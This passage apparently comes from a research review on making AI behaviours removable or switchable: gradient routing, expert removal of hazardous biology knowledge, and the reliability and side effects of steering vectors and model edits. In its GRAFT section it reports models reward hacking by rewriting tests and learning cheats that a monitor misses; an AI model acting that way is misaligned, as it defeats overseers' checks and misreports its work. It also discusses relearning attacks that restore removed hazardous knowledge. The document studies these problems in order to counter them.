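For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The core data included general scientific papers, so a difference on virology papers would reflect their subject rather than their format.

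GRAM nearly matched filtering on general text and on individual domains, whether their modules were on or off, though filtering used five times as much computation to produce its five models. With its module on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. In a few illustrative sentences, turning off a module hurt predictions mainly on technical words, such as "latency" and "viral" in a sentence about herpes, and hardly affected the grammar around them.

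The relearning test used about half a million tokens from each removed domain, repeated up to 200 times. GRAM again resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but relearning undid most of the unlearning method's effect.

The modules can also be switched partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on its domain rose smoothly with that number, while performance on general text stayed level. The steering vectors of Panickssery and colleagues never gave such a reliable range of adjustment, but they acted on behaviours that nobody had isolated during training.

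### Sixteen settings from one model

Four modules that can each be on or off give 2⁴ = 16 settings, and filtering would need 16 training runs to cover them all. The main experiments cover six settings: all modules off, each one on alone, and all four on together. With all four on, the model performed about as well on virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never run with all four on during training. This is good evidence for composition, one of the five conditions for an ideal flag.

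LoRA adapters are the main alternative to GRAM. The developer first trains a model without data from the four domains, freezes it, and then trains a separate adapter on each domain. Each adapter holds its domain's knowledge, so removing the adapter removes the knowledge. Many developers already know how to train adapters, and at 800 million parameters, adapters used one at a time matched GRAM. But when Roland and colleagues added all four adapters together, performance fell in every domain.

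The shape of the added weights does not seem to explain why GRAM's modules combine better than adapters. In a smaller test with one module or adapter per domain, GRAM's results changed little when its modules were shaped like adapters, and the results of adapter training changed little when it used small feed-forward blocks. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. One possibility is that the adapters all learn some of the same adjustments, for example towards technical writing in general, so adding four adapters applies those adjustments four times. GRAM's core learns from specialised text too, so it can hold what the domains share.

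GRAM can use more modules, at least for simple topics. With 20 story topics instead of 4, it kept its performance on general stories and on topics whose modules were switched on, but removed the switched-off topics slightly less thoroughly. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a finer division, which gives each source, such as a single Wikipedia article, its own random selection of neurons from a shared pool. The developer can make the model forget a source by no longer applying its selection, without changing any weights.

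A pool of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ different groups of ten, so each article can have its own group. But if 10,000 articles each use ten of those neurons, each neuron is used by 100 articles on average. Because the groups overlap, this design relies on different articles rarely sharing many neurons.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the main comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology on and the other domains off. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. The ratio for the removed domains fell as the models grew, so larger models lost a greater share of what an ordinary model of their size would have learned. In small models, most of the progress on any domain is probably progress in general English, which removing a module does not affect. The larger models were still better at the removed domains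 than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

Larger models also recovered less in the relearning test, partly because of the test's design. It always used about half a million tokens per domain, while the original training data grew with the model. Those tokens equalled more than a fifth of the domain's original data for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker with a fixed supply of virology papers would face the same disadvantage, but one whose supply grew with the model might not.

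The two largest sizes had only one training run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a change in how they combined gradients rather than to the model's size.

### Missing labels and absorption

So far, every text came with a correct label. A real training set has trillions of tokens, and some virology will always turn up in unlabelled web pages. To imitate this, Roland and colleagues hid the labels of half the data from models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM ran and updated all its parts on it. The researchers then turned off all four domains:

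| Method | Removed domains | General text |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Filtering | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.85 | not compared here |

Filtering is usually the standard for removal, but here it did much worse than GRAM because the filtered model was trained on half of the virology papers. GRAM was trained on all of them and still retained less virology knowledge once its modules were switched off.

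The proposed reason, called absorption, is that once a module has learned some virology from labelled texts, training on unlabelled virology texts tends to strengthen that module instead of teaching the same things to the core. A simple example shows how this could happen. Each part's contribution is its input weight multiplied by its output weight, and the contributions should add up to 1. Training on labelled texts has already raised both of the module's weights to 0.8, while both of the core's weights are 0.1. The total is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65, which leaves an error of 0.35.

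The gradient for each weight is proportional to the error times the other weight in its pair. An unlabelled example therefore pushes the module's weights with a strength of 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 and the core's with 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. After a step of size 0.1, the contributions change like this:

| Part | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology module | 0.6400 | 0.6856 | 0.0456 |
| Core | 0.0100 | 0.0107 | 0.0007 |

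The module learns 64 times as much as the core from the same example, even without a mask directing learning to it. Real networks are far more complicated, but the same effect could occur wherever a module already has useful detectors for a topic.

Shilov and colleagues found direct signs of absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Without masking, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates in the removable weights than in the others. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After they deleted the removable weights, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

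The explanation is still uncertain. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same difference in updates in small experiments and did not find a strong one. The missing labels in GRAM's test were also random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss one kind of virology, such as laboratory methods discussed in casual language. A module that had never seen labelled examples of that kind might not absorb it.

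### Moving knowledge into removable experts

GRAM requires the developer to choose the domains before training starts, so it doesn't help with existing models, in which knowledge of virology is spread across the weights. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REX, a method for moving hazardous knowledge after the original training. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which a router picks the feed-forward blocks, or experts, that process each token. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, each layer has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them, along with one that always runs.

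REX has five steps:

1. Find the eight experts in each layer that hazardous texts use most often compared with general texts.
2. Add copies of these experts to the layer, and scale down the originals.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous texts update only the new experts, and general texts update only the old ones. Extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep general text away from them.
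4. Remove the new experts.
5. Clean up what remains with a light application of RMU.

Jin and colleagues tested the result on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU for general knowledge. These are the percentages for biology in Qwen3.5:

| Version | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 82.4 |
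| New experts removed, no clean-up | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Clean-up alone, on the original model | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| New experts removed, then clean-up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same cleaned model with the new experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

The last two rows show the two positions of the switch, and both work fairly well. But removing the experts alone left more than half of the knowledge above chance in the old weights. Gradient masks can control where new knowledge goes, but they do not erase knowledge already stored elsewhere. The switch also affected neighbouring subjects. In another model, Intern-S2, the version with the experts removed scored 68.2% on biology and health subjects, against 85.8% for a model with only the clean-up. The two scored about the same on all other subjects.

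Jin and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material taken out. When they kept the new experts attached during this training and removed them afterwards, the model scored 42.8% on hazardous biology. A model that had only received RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. When they removed the experts before training, the REX model reached 63.0%. Someone who downloads the public version would have to train it without the experts, because the developer has kept them. REX therefore protects much better against training that the developer does before release than against training that others do afterwards.

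### From knowledge to dispositions

Virology, Lisp and Spanish are easy to label, because a document's source or language usually shows which domain it belongs to. Dispositions such as honesty and flattery have no such boundary. A flattering reply and a candid one can discuss the same topic in almost the same words, and ordinary web text contains both without labels. GRAM's experiments included no module for a disposition.

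Cloud and colleagues made an early attempt to build in separable parts during training, on a very small scale. They trained a network to move around a grid towards two kinds of square, diamonds and ghosts, and routed what it learned about each to its own module. Deleting the ghost module steered the network towards the diamonds, even when only 1% of the training data had labels.

Ward and colleagues have come closest to isolating a disposition in a language model. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by cheating, for example by rewriting a test so that its code passes. Developers often use a monitor to catch and penalise cheating, but the model can then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Their method, GRAFT, does not change the reward and instead adds two adapters to the model. Attempts the monitor flags update only one adapter, which the developer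 deletes after training. All other attempts update both.

The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code. The monitor recognised only one of three ways to cheat. When detected cheating was penalised, the model gave up that method and used another in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the model cheated in up to 38% of attempts during training, but in almost none after the researchers deleted one of its two adapters. The share of puzzles it solved honestly also rose by about 16 percentage points. When they used both adapters without routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

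This result depends less on absorption than it seems to. The model could already earn full reward by cheating in the way the monitor caught, so training put little pressure on it to learn other ways to cheat, and there was almost no unflagged cheating to update the remaining adapter.

A test with a 32-billion-parameter model avoids this problem because its training examples were fixed. Half of them contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. Ward and colleagues then told the trained models to cheat on 99 new programming tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while a model trained only on honest examples cheated on roughly 30% of the tasks and one with two adapters but no routing cheated on 80%. Most of the models rarely cheated without being told to, so the comparison in that case was less clear. Each method was also trained only once.

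A developer could try the same approach on flattery by having a monitor flag flattering answers during training. This would mainly catch flattery that the model learns during that training. If the original model already flatters, deleting the adapter won't remove that tendency, because it is in the frozen weights. GRAFT can also put useful skills into the adapter that the developer deletes, and Ward and colleagues report that it often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does.

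### Post-training, scale and shared knowledge

GRAM's modules have been through only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Chatbots then go through instruction training and reinforcement learning, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether these would strengthen or weaken the separation. Their post on Anthropic's alignment blog lists instruction training as an open problem. Thinking modes are a reason for concern, since reinforcement learning moved long reasoning into a mode that was supposed to exclude it. REX and GRAFT are more encouraging because both kept routing the updates during further training.

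It is also unknown how well GRAM would work at larger scale. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers tested how well it predicted text, not whether it could help with a real task. A model that reasons better might also work out some of the missing virology or learn it from papers that a user pastes into the conversation. One reply under Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong accepts this but argues that removal still helps, because the user has to supply a great deal of material and a company that runs the model itself can watch for it.

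Some knowledge may not be separable. A virologist designing a vaccine uses much of the same biology as an attacker designing a weapon. If that biology goes into the module, turning the module off also takes it away from people with harmless questions, as happened with the health subjects in Intern-S2. If it stays in the core, an attacker can still use it. Gradient routing lets a developer choose between these outcomes, but it can't make the same knowledge available for vaccines without also making it available for weapons.

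## Does a switch work on every input?

Gradient routing lets a developer choose where a network will store something it learns, but steering vectors and edits have to work on networks that weren't designed to have switches. Researchers usually judge these methods by their average performance on test prompts that resemble the training prompts. To work like a configuration flag, a method would also have to work when a user rewords the request, translates it, puts it in another context or asks for a long answer.

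### Averages that hide reversals

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study systematically how the effect of a steering vector varies from one input to the next. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and attitudes, in two chat models. For each question they computed

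m = score of the answer that matches the behaviour − score of the other answer

from the raw scores that the model assigns to the two answers before softmax. They steered with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the values of m. The slope of this line, which they call steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended and negative if it does the opposite. Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope. In several datasets, the vector backfired on almost half of the questions.

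An invented example shows how an average can conceal this. Suppose a developer steers a model towards candour and tests five requests, where a positive m means that the candid answer is the more likely one:

| Request | m before | m after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | −1.0 | 2.0 | +3.0 |
| Is Istanbul the capital of Turkey? | −0.5 | 2.0 | +2.5 |
| Is my tax plan legal? | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1.0 |
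| Is my poem ready to publish? | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Can I stop taking my medicine? | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Although the average change is +0.8, the model favours the candid answer on three of the five requests both before and after steering. It becomes candid about two capitals but starts to flatter users about a poem and a medicine. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the candid one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls from 73% to 38% for the medicine. A larger multiplier would not help. If the effects grow in proportion, doubling it raises the average change to +1.6 but also doubles the harm to the answers about the poem and the medicine.

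Some of the variation that Tan and colleagues found came from irrelevant details. They had balanced the training data so that the matching answer was A as often as B, and "Yes" as often as "No". The vectors still steered better towards one letter or word than the other, and the favoured one varied by dataset. This bias accounted for much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

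They also tested the vectors in new contexts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer in the original setting usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Qwen 1.5. Steering carried over somewhat less well when the model's unsteered behaviour differed between the two settings. This is a problem for using the vectors as switches, because developers mostly want a switch to make a model do what it otherwise would not.

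Nearly all of these tests score a single letter or word, which only imperfectly predicts how well a switch works on longer answers. For example, Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector worked better in free text than on multiple-choice questions.

### Geometric signs of an unreliable vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of the training activations that would predict which steering vectors work poorly. They tested Llama 2 on 36 similar datasets. On about a third of the questions, steering shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

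One useful property was directional agreement, meaning how closely the differences from single pairs of answers point the same way as their mean, the steering vector. The cosine of the angle between a difference and the mean is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Take two behaviours with two training pairs each:

| Behaviour | Difference for pair 1 | Difference for pair 2 | Mean | Cosine with the mean |
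|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | (1, −0.2) | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| B | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

Both behaviours have the same steering vector. It closely fits each pair for A, but for B it is a compromise between two quite different directions. In the experiments, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets with high agreement, and also on datasets where the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped little along the steering direction.

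Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (variance of the matching activations + variance of the other activations)

where v is the steering vector and each variance is a sum over all dimensions. Across datasets and layers, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which means that it accounts for about 58% of the variation. They also generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. There, the ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector matched that direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that many vectors fail because averaging has not recovered the right direction, though the evidence is only correlational. The steerability in this study is also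 an average for a whole dataset. A low ratio can warn a developer about a vector, but a high one does not identify the questions on which the vector will backfire.

Not every measure of separation is useful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the mean difference and the quality of steering. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because size alone doesn't measure scatter. Behaviours A and B, for example, have mean differences of the same length.

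Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some of the unpredictability would remain even with a very good vector. In their model, the ideal push for an input leads straight from its current activation to one that fluently expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many inputs deviates slightly from this line, which may help or hinder depending on how the other concepts in that input combine. They prove that the difference between the two activations is enough to estimate the size of the deviation's effect, but not whether it helps. The overall trend is therefore predictable, but single outcomes are not. The proof only rules out prediction from that difference alone. A developer could still learn from past successes and failures, or run the steered model and check its answer.

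### One trait under several personas

A model may also encode the same trait differently in different contexts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from a workshop at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes an experiment that prompted models to adopt various personas and recomputed the trait vectors under each one. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness varied materially with the persona. These differences corresponded to differences in how steering changed the model's behaviour and how well classifiers detected the trait.

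Researchers usually compute vectors from the default assistant, so a switch may weaken as the model moves away from that role, such as when an attack gives it another character. Changing the language can have a similar effect. For example, the Assistant Axis thresholds from English did not transfer to other languages.

### Three methods on up to 36 models

Researchers often demonstrate a steering method on only a few models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three well-known methods much more widely:

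- Function vectors summarise a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The experimenter shows the model examples of the task, averages the outputs of the attention heads that seem to matter most, and adds the sum to a prompt that contains no examples.
- Task vectors have the same purpose, but the experimenter copies the residual stream at one layer from a prompt with examples into a prompt without them.
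- DoLa is meant to make answers more factual. It favours tokens whose probability rises most between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges gradually.

They tried the two kinds of vector on 11 tasks and up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A model that sees five examples sets the standard. The table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task in which a vector reached at least half, three quarters, nine tenths or all of that model's accuracy:

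| Method | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vectors, tuned | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vectors | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

Tuning helped a lot, although these figures are optimistic because they use the best result over all settings. Even then, about a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half the standard. Translation from English into another language was especially hard to steer in many models. In one Mistral model, the function vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, whereas the theory behind function vectors is that a handful of heads carry the task.

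DoLa did worse. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of the original 7-billion-parameter Llama from 26% to 32%, but of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three declined. In the models that Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so a comparison with earlier layers could hardly separate them.

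### Edits under realistic questioning

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows that much of the success of model editing depended on the form of the test. Methods such as ROME had scored close to 100% on the edited prompt, which made editing seem much more reliable than steering.

Suppose an edit is meant to make a model answer that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The usual test checks the model's first token, adds the correct token to the text even if the model chose a different one, and then checks the next. This procedure, called teacher forcing, is common in training, but in a test it gives the model part of the answer and prevents one mistake from causing others. If a model gets each token of a four-token answer right with probability 0.9 when the previous tokens are correct, it scores 90% on average under teacher forcing. When it continues from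 its own tokens, it produces the whole answer only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. The usual test also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, so later errors do not count.

Yang and colleagues changed one part of the test at a time, using Llama 3 8B and 3,000 questions from their own dataset, QAEdit. These are the success rates in percent for ROME, MEMIT and WISE, a method that keeps edits in an added memory. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it:

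| Form of the test | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| With a task instruction before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| A language model judges the answer as right or wrong | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

Teacher forcing changed the results substantially, but letting the model finish its own answer changed them more. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen correctly and then kept repeating the name. Another wrote that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd". The scoring in the bottom row could be slightly too strict, since a user may still get the right name from a repetitive answer, but an answer that goes on to contradict itself is a real failure.

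Across all the methods and three models, average success on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. On paraphrased questions, it fell from 77.9% to 35.1%. On CounterFact, success on the edited prompts fell less, from 96.5% to 55.7%. GRACE, another method with an added memory, had almost no success in realistic tests and lowered all these averages.

### Old answers, negations and true-or-false questions

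An edit that works on a plain prompt can fail when the context changes. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) call this superficial editing in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. In their example, an edited model correctly completes "The President of the United States is" with the new president's name. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before that prompt, the model returns to the old answer.

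Xie and colleagues tried three kinds of added context on Llama 3 8B. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to every plain prompt. It returned to the old one in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about the old answer, in 68.2% after repetitions of the old answer, and in 34.5% after a question like the one about Biden. The researchers had selected cases prone to such reversals, so these are not general failure rates. All three contexts mention the old answer, so the model may sometimes be copying it. But the researchers traced part of the effect to attention heads in later layers that still encode the original fact. This fits the earlier suspicion that an edit can override a fact without removing it.

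Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, asked whether an edit changes what a model takes to be true or only ties a name to a new word. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", and it should classify the statement that her mother language is English as true.

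They tested nine methods after 2,000 edits. The table gives MEMIT's results in percent. Negated prompts should almost never produce the new answer, and true-or-false accuracy should be close to 100%.

| Dataset | Llama 3, plain prompt | Llama 3, negated prompt | Qwen2.5, plain prompt | Qwen2.5, true or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
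| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 69.9 | 14.9 |

On three of the four datasets, the edited Llama usually gave the new answer even when the prompt negated it. Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse, editing in statements that the new answer was *not* correct. When they used MEMIT to do this on CounterFact, Llama still gave the new answer to the plain prompt 81.5% of the time. The word "not" evidently had little influence on what the edit stored.

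They describe this as a collapse on all the datasets, which is too strong, since negated prompts rarely triggered the edit on Wiki-CounterFact. Some of the errors may also reflect a general difficulty with negation. The true-or-false results are harder to explain this way. Guessing would be right about half the time, so accuracies of 14% or 15% suggest that the model often rejected the statement it had learned to complete.

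### Ripple effects

Changing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it, and researchers call these further changes ripple effects. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the model's answers should also place it in France and have visitors pay for their tickets in euros. The edit should not change the tower's height or the year it opened.

ROME does not ensure that related facts change with the edited one, because the value it inserts can make the model write "Paris" after certain prompts without giving later layers the information used to work out the country or the currency. Liu and colleagues cite work in which edited models often failed at questions requiring several steps of reasoning. Ripple effects also make side effects harder to measure. A test that counts any change to a related fact as an error would penalise an edit that moves the Space Needle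 to Paris for also moving it to France.

### How much better methods recover

The evidence is mixed on whether better training pairs produce more reliable steering vectors. Braun and colleagues compared seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, but none of the seven clearly worked best and all of them left many reversals. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), however, reports that success depends strongly on which activations go into the vector. Its scores use the best layer and strength for each method, so they may overstate what a developer would get from one fixed setting. Choosing better activations can therefore help, but rewriting the prompts alone seems to help little.

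Learning the intervention makes it more effective. On the smaller Gemma model in SteerScope, the learned method A-PSR raised concept expression about four times as much as a plain difference between averages did.

Another remedy is to vary the strength from one input to the next. The gate that Lee, Padhi and colleagues built for refusal switches a fixed push on or off. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead let the activation determine the strength:

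h′ = h + (c · h + b)d

where d is a fixed steering direction, and c and b are learned. They learned these values from just ten example answers per task. In the candour example, such a rule could set the strength to zero for the poem and the medicine. That would remove both reversals and raise the average change from 0.8 to 1.3. It could only do so if the activations indicated in advance which requests would go wrong.

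Averaged over 11 tasks, the learned strength beat a fixed strength for all four models and all three ways of computing the direction. It also matched or exceeded LoRA when there was little training data. A simpler method that uses a classifier to scale a fixed push did no better than a fixed strength, so adapting to the input is not enough by itself. These averages don't show how many individual inputs still move the wrong way. On several tasks, steering with the learned strength worked even with a random direction, though usually less well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that d is the direction the model uses for the behaviour.

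Varying the strength cannot fix a direction that is wrong for the context. *IDEEA* (2026) groups similar activations into clusters and picks a direction for each input, for example from the nearest cluster. *MetaSteer* (2026) replaces the fixed direction with a learned, nonlinear intervention that depends on the context. Either approach would suit a trait that a model encodes one way when playing a consultant and another way when playing a ghost. Both also move further from the idea that a behaviour is a single direction.

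### A poor method or more than one behaviour

A switch can fail because the developer used the wrong method, or because the model has no single behaviour that corresponds to the label. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers a way to distinguish some of these cases. He applies the model's final matrix to activations from earlier layers and counts how often it already produces the right answer. He then trains a small nonlinear network to help read the answer from the same activations. There are three possible results:

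- If even the trained network fails, the concept is not yet present at that layer, and no steering method should work there.
- If only the trained network succeeds, the concept is present but in a form that adding a mean difference cannot control.
- If the final matrix succeeds without help, simple steering should work.

Across 24 small groups of concepts and five models, the accuracy of the final matrix at its best layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91. Continents were easy to steer, but steering had almost no effect on whether a number was odd or even. Some failures clearly came from the method. In two models, steering facts at the middle layer, a common choice, had no effect, but steering at a layer chosen by this accuracy changed the answer. However, the concepts all had one-word answers, unlike flattery.

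There are signs that broader behaviours are often hard to steer partly because one label covers several behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were hard to steer in Llama 2 were mostly hard to steer in Qwen 1.5 too, with a rank correlation of 0.77, although the two models differ in size, design and training. They suggest that some datasets may combine several behaviours that the model treats as separate, but poor questions could also produce the same pattern. In his thesis, also titled *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun concludes that a single linear direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) likewise treats low agreement between differences as a sign that they are scattered or fall into several groups.

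Flattery could well be such a mixture. Agreeing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, praising a weak poem and giving in to an insistent user may each have its own direction. A developer could test this by computing a separate vector for each behaviour and checking whether the reversals disappear. If they do, flattery needs several switches. If not, either the method is inadequate or the behaviours need dividing further.

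This explanation does not apply to editing, because the native language of Danielle Darrieux is a single fact. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the objective, which rewards the model for producing the new answer but does not cover cases where that answer would be wrong. The original edit was easy because it only had to change one completion. An editor could add negated prompts and implied facts to the objective, but would then have to change more of the network's behaviour.

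## Does a switch leave other behaviours alone?

A switch that works on every input is still a poor flag if flipping it changes other behaviours. Measuring these side effects requires a table like the invented one for flattery, refusal and brevity. Ong and colleagues filled in such a table for three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They scored 67 behaviours, such as empathy and adding security checks to code. In each model, they steered only the behaviours whose steering vectors reliably had the intended effect, which left 47 to 52 of the 67.

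### Computing one cell

Take the cell where the row is thoroughness and the column is uncertainty disclosure, which means admitting what one doesn't know. Ong and colleagues computed it in six steps:

1. Compute a steering vector for thoroughness from about 50 contrasting pairs of prompts.
2. Find the range of strengths that leaves the text fluent, and choose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
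3. At each strength, have the model answer 96 prompts four times each. The prompts include vague requests, coding problems, angry customers and borderline-harmful questions.
4. Have another language model rate every answer for uncertainty disclosure on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the ratings and record its slope.
6. Average the 96 slopes.

The slope for a prompt is

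slope = sum of (α − mean α) × rating / sum of (α − mean α)²

Suppose the strengths are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 times the typical activation length, and the average ratings are 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.3. The slope is then 0.013/0.001 = 13. Multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a rise of 0.52 points from one end to the other.

A cell counts as a side effect only if its average is too large to be due to chance, after a correction for the thousands of cells in the table. The experiment could usually detect effects of about 0.1 points or larger. Each model's table is based on about 128,000 answers, and the judge rated every answer for all 67 behaviours.

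### Common side effects with a shared pattern

Steering one behaviour changed another in 33% of pairs in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and in about 50% in the other two. That makes 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, which a user might not notice, but a few exceeded a full point. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards explaining its policies raised its initiative (its tendency to offer unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

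Some behaviours were much easier to isolate than others. In the same model, steering its initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent changed only 9.

Some pairs of behaviours are bound to interact because of what the words mean. An answer can hardly be both minimal and full of examples. Ong and colleagues therefore identified the pairs that almost never occur together in ordinary answers. These pairs made up 12–17% of the side effects, no more than their share of all pairs. Answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in the table.

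Much of the table follows one pattern, which accounts for about 64% of its variance. At one end the model elaborates, with more initiative, examples and background, and at the other it is terse. To estimate how many separate patterns the table contains, Ong and colleagues calculated its effective dimension:

effective dimension = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where each p is the share of the variance that one pattern explains. Ten equal patterns give 10, while two patterns with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give only 1.5. After putting all the measured behaviours on the same scale, they found 4.6 to 4.9 effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled tables. About 50 switches therefore act mostly through around five shared patterns. The smaller patterns still matter, because roughly half the individual side effects owe more to them than to elaboration.

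### Effects that run in opposite directions

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs.

This rules out predicting side effects from how similar two steering vectors are. The cosine similarity of A to B is the same as that of B to A, so it predicts the same effect in both directions. If one effect is positive and the other negative, at least one prediction has the wrong sign. Any other symmetric measure has the same problem. In the experiments, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best variant explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not help predict its effect on refusal either, so low similarity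 is no evidence that steering is safe.

Raj reached a similar conclusion by steering his four models at seven depths. The cosine between two vectors was weakly related to the signed effect of one behaviour on the other (rank correlation 0.29), and its size was almost unrelated to the size of the effect (0.04).

Ong and colleagues replaced the symmetric measure with one that uses two vectors per behaviour. The steering vector vᵢ describes how the developer pushes behaviour i. A second vector, rⱼ, predicts the rating for behaviour j from activations a few layers later. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones, using only ordinary, unsteered answers. The forecast is

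predicted effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The two effects can therefore have opposite signs. For example, suppose we leave out W, and thoroughness has v = (1, 0) and r = (0.9, −0.3), while uncertainty disclosure has v = (0, 1) and r = (0.4, 0.9). The effect of thoroughness on disclosure is then (1, 0) · (0.4, 0.9) = 0.4, and the effect of disclosure on thoroughness is (0, 1) · (0.9, −0.3) = −0.3.

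Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Its advantage over cosine similarity on the same pairs was only 1 to 4 percentage points, which could be chance. Its clearer benefit is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering vector.

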